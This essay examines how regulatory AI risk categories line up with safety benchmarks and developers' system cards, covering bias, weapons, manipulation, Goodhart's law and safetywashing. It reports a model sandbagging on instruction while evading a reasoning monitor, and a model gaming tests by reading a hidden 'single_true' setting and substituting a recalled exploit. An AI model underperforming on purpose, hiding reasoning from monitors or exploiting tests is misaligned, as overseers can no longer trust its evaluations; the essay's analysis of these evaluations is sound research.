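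The only test for loss of control is a set of multiple-choice questions about the model's wishes, such as gaining power or staying in operation, and about which side it would take if other AI systems opposed their human operators. The answers show how a model describes itself, which may be quite different from how it acts. A model could choose the reassuring answer every time and still join an unauthorised message board if it came across one during a task.

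Emmerson and colleagues let users decide how much a model's capability should count against it:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is a measure of general capability, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose model A has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, while model B has 60 and 20. With *w* at 0, capability is ignored, so A scores 80 and B scores 60. With *w* at 0.5, A scores about 57 and B about 69. Which model looks safer depends on how much weight capability is given, which is a judgment that can't be settled by a benchmark.

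This project arranged its evidence according to the EU's list. The list had less influence on the evidence itself, because researchers had developed many of the benchmarks for other purposes.

### What two developers tested in September 2026

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and safety. Two cards from the same week show what companies test much better than public benchmarks do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model with the Critical cyber rating. The table lists the main kinds of test in each.

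| Danger | Anthropic, 1 September | OpenAI, 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Experts and non-experts try to plan attacks with the model; virology tasks; evading DNA-order screening; biological design | Questions on virology and laboratory mistakes; predicting how proteins and viruses behave; outside tests by SecureBio |
| Cyberattacks | Finding software flaws and turning known ones into working attacks | Similar benchmarks; reverse engineering; supervised attempts on a real browser and operating system |
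| Automated AI research | Measures of how much the model speeds up the company's research; outside tests by METR | Debugging past experiments; training and improving small models |
| Evading human control | Automated audits of behaviour; hiding side tasks from a monitor; monitoring of staff use | Hiding reasoning, underperforming on purpose or sabotaging code; replaying more than 54,000 internal coding tasks |
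| Manipulation | Simulated influence campaigns run by an agent | Not a tracked category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |

Both companies test whether a model can evade oversight, a subject on which Prandi and colleagues found no questions. Some of this difference may reflect a change since 2025, but some arises because system cards cover tests that public benchmarks leave out. Comparing these sources can't show how much each factor contributes.

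A category can also cover more than its tests do. The EU's weapons category includes radiological and nuclear dangers, but the weapons tests used in the two companies' risk ratings cover only chemical and biological weapons, and most are about biology. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological threats because they could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons too.

Even a well-designed test may need considerable interpretation. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge someone would need to make a biological weapon. Astra answered 63% correctly, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, to avoid mistaking a refusal for a lack of knowledge, the score rose to 90%, above the warning level.

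To measure manipulation, Anthropic tested a version of its model without the usual safeguards. The model scored within the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test seemed too easy to reveal differences between strong models, and because the model was persuading simulated people rather than real ones.

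Companies also change their assessments for reasons other than test scores. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents showed that seemingly unlikely behaviour was possible, and Anthropic accounted for this without needing a new legal category.

### The risks developers write down

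System cards come from a few large companies. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 for *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, which gives a much broader view of what developers worry about. A model card is a page that documents a model, and its author may be a large company or a student.

Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template blank. Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from the remaining sections. They compared these with 869 real events in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mainly from news reports.

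| Type of risk or harm | Share of developers' mentions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 2% |

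Malicious use is the category where developers' mentions fall furthest below the incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The developer of a video model can see that it produces realistic faces, and one card in the catalogue lists this as a risk, but the fraud also depends on a criminal, a victim and a believable story. Bias and technical faults are easier to find because a developer can test for them with only the model and a set of questions.

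This supports the idea that developers attend to what they can measure, but the comparison has weaknesses. Journalists are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a job applicant's unexplained rejection, so the incident figures probably understate discrimination. The two columns also count different things, since a developer's mention takes only one sentence, while an incident involves an actual harm or failure. Most cards describe models that no frontier law would cover.

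Academic researchers had different priorities from developers. Social, economic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection drawn from published frameworks, but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues regard the researchers' greater attention to these harms as foresight, because such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace to a cause. Malicious use made up 17% of the researchers' risks, so they overlooked fraud much less than developers did.

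The newer laws on frontier models would do little about this gap. A scam that costs a family its savings is far too small for SB 53 to cover, and the EU code's definition of manipulation concerns large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The frauds that dominate the records fall mostly under ordinary criminal law, which targets the criminal and does not require the developer to test anything.

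### Which came first, the category or the test

Categories and tests sometimes match because a law made companies test for something, and sometimes because lawmakers wrote down what companies were already testing.

Frontier safety frameworks are the clearest case of law following company practice. OpenAI published its first in December 2023, and more companies followed after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, all before the EU's code and SB 53 required frameworks in 2025. Stelling and colleagues describe how laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold the companies that write them accountable.

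The code's four risks are also nearly the same as those in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which tracked cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The code has loss of control in place of autonomy. When the drafters made discrimination an optional category in March 2025, their list moved closer to OpenAI's. They may not have copied it, because both groups could draw on the same expert discussions. But the drafters had said that they considered whether anyone had already shown how to assess parts of a risk, which favours risks that laboratories test for.

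Manipulation is the best example of influence in the other direction. Anthropic's own safety policy of February 2026 has no category for manipulating the public. Yet seven months later, Anthropic compared a test result with a manipulation threshold that it called a "tier", the word it uses for levels in its Frontier Compliance Framework. It wrote that framework to comply with the EU code and laws such as SB 53. SB 53 does not list manipulation, but the EU code has required tiers for it since July 2025, so the code is the most likely reason for the threshold.

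The test may predate the threshold, since a company has other reasons to check whether its model would run a propaganda campaign. The code has also had less visible effect on OpenAI, which has published no tiers for manipulation.

Some tests could not have existed before the law. Emmerson and colleagues mention EU-Agent-Bench, a 2025 benchmark that checks whether agents break EU legal norms in invented scenarios. New York City's bias audits only partly fit this pattern, because the four-fifths rule is decades older than the law that made employers publish their ratios.

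Neither explanation fully accounts for discrimination. BBQ, a bias test published in 2022, supplied 96% of the bias questions that Prandi and colleagues found, but discrimination is not on the EU's list, so having a test is not enough to put a risk there. Loss of control is on the list, although Prandi and colleagues found no questions on evading oversight or self-replication in the same collection.

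Companies continued testing for bias after the drafters made it optional. Anthropic still ran BBQ in September 2026, but as part of its general safety evaluations rather than the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a catastrophic-risk threshold. When OpenAI found that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, it had to encrypt the model, restrict access and pause work that did not meet the new rules. A bad result on BBQ has no comparable fixed consequence. Categories may therefore affect what a company must do about a result more than whether it runs the test.

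### When the score becomes the goal

Attaching consequences to a test creates a problem that economists call Goodhart's law. In its usual short form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It is based on the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments rely on them to control the economy.

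Suppose a law requires a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a regulator checks this with 100 questions that stand for 10,000 possible requests. The model refuses 60% of them. The developer then trains it on the 100 test questions until it refuses every one, but its other answers do not change:

(100 + 0.6 × 9,900) ÷ 10,000 = 60.4%

The score has risen from 60% to 100%, but the model is barely safer. The Chinese rules make this problem more likely because each company writes the questions its own model must pass.

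Models can also exploit a test without anyone intending it. In one OpenAI test, a model had to pick the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target. The test was meant to hide the number of correct answers, but some early versions of Astra worked it out from a setting in the test environment that contained "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test. In ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. It scored 100% overall, but OpenAI warned that such recall may have inflated the result.

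A further difficulty is that companies have reason to prefer low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. A company could lower its model's score by giving the model poor tools or too little time, or by treating refusals as evidence that it can't do the task. OpenAI partly counters this by counting refusals as successes in its biology tests. It has also built a version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends, so Astra could not have memorised them.

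"Safetywashing" is a related problem that can occur even when no one is trying to raise the test score. Prandi and colleagues use the term in discussing research that suggests high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect a model's general ability and size rather than deliberate work on safety. Suppose a model answers 70% of exam questions correctly and its larger successor answers 90%. If every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, the developer can report that hallucinations have fallen by two thirds, although it only trained a bigger model.

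Under the scheme that produced the 88.2% figure, the successor would even seem to have improved on manipulation. It may be more dangerous, since a model that knows more can probably tell a more convincing lie. A regulator can check for this problem by comparing safety scores with general ability across many models. If the two rise together almost perfectly, the safety score adds very little information.

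### The case for naming a risk before anyone can test it

These problems might seem to support OpenAI's rule of tracking a risk only if it can measure the capability behind it. If a category has no sound test, a company may invent a poor one, pass it and tell the public the risk is under control.

The opposite view is that nobody will pay for a difficult test until a law or policy gives them a reason to. Prandi and colleagues recommend that the AI Office commission new tests for the gaps they found. The Office's own tender, in which one lot covers loss of control, follows much the same logic.

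OpenAI's experience with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, supports this view. The company made sandbagging a research category in April 2025 and was reporting figures on it by September 2026. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which it had underperformed. The same monitor had caught nearly all such questions with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

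OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly trying to underperform on tests, a behavior known as sandbagging. Researchers elsewhere were also developing tests for sandbagging, so OpenAI's decision to name it as a risk doesn't fully explain why the company investigated it. But a company that studied only the risks it could already measure would have had less reason to investigate. The finding affects how far anyone can trust reassuring test scores in biology or AI research.

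The case for naming a risk early is weaker when the test for it remains poor. Anthropic had a category for manipulation, a threshold and a score, but still could not tell whether its model had crossed the threshold. Publishing an inconclusive result is more useful than publishing nothing, because other researchers can see what a better test would need, such as real people instead of simulated ones. But the EU code requires signatories to decide before release whether each risk is acceptable, and an inconclusive test leaves that decision to the company's judgment.
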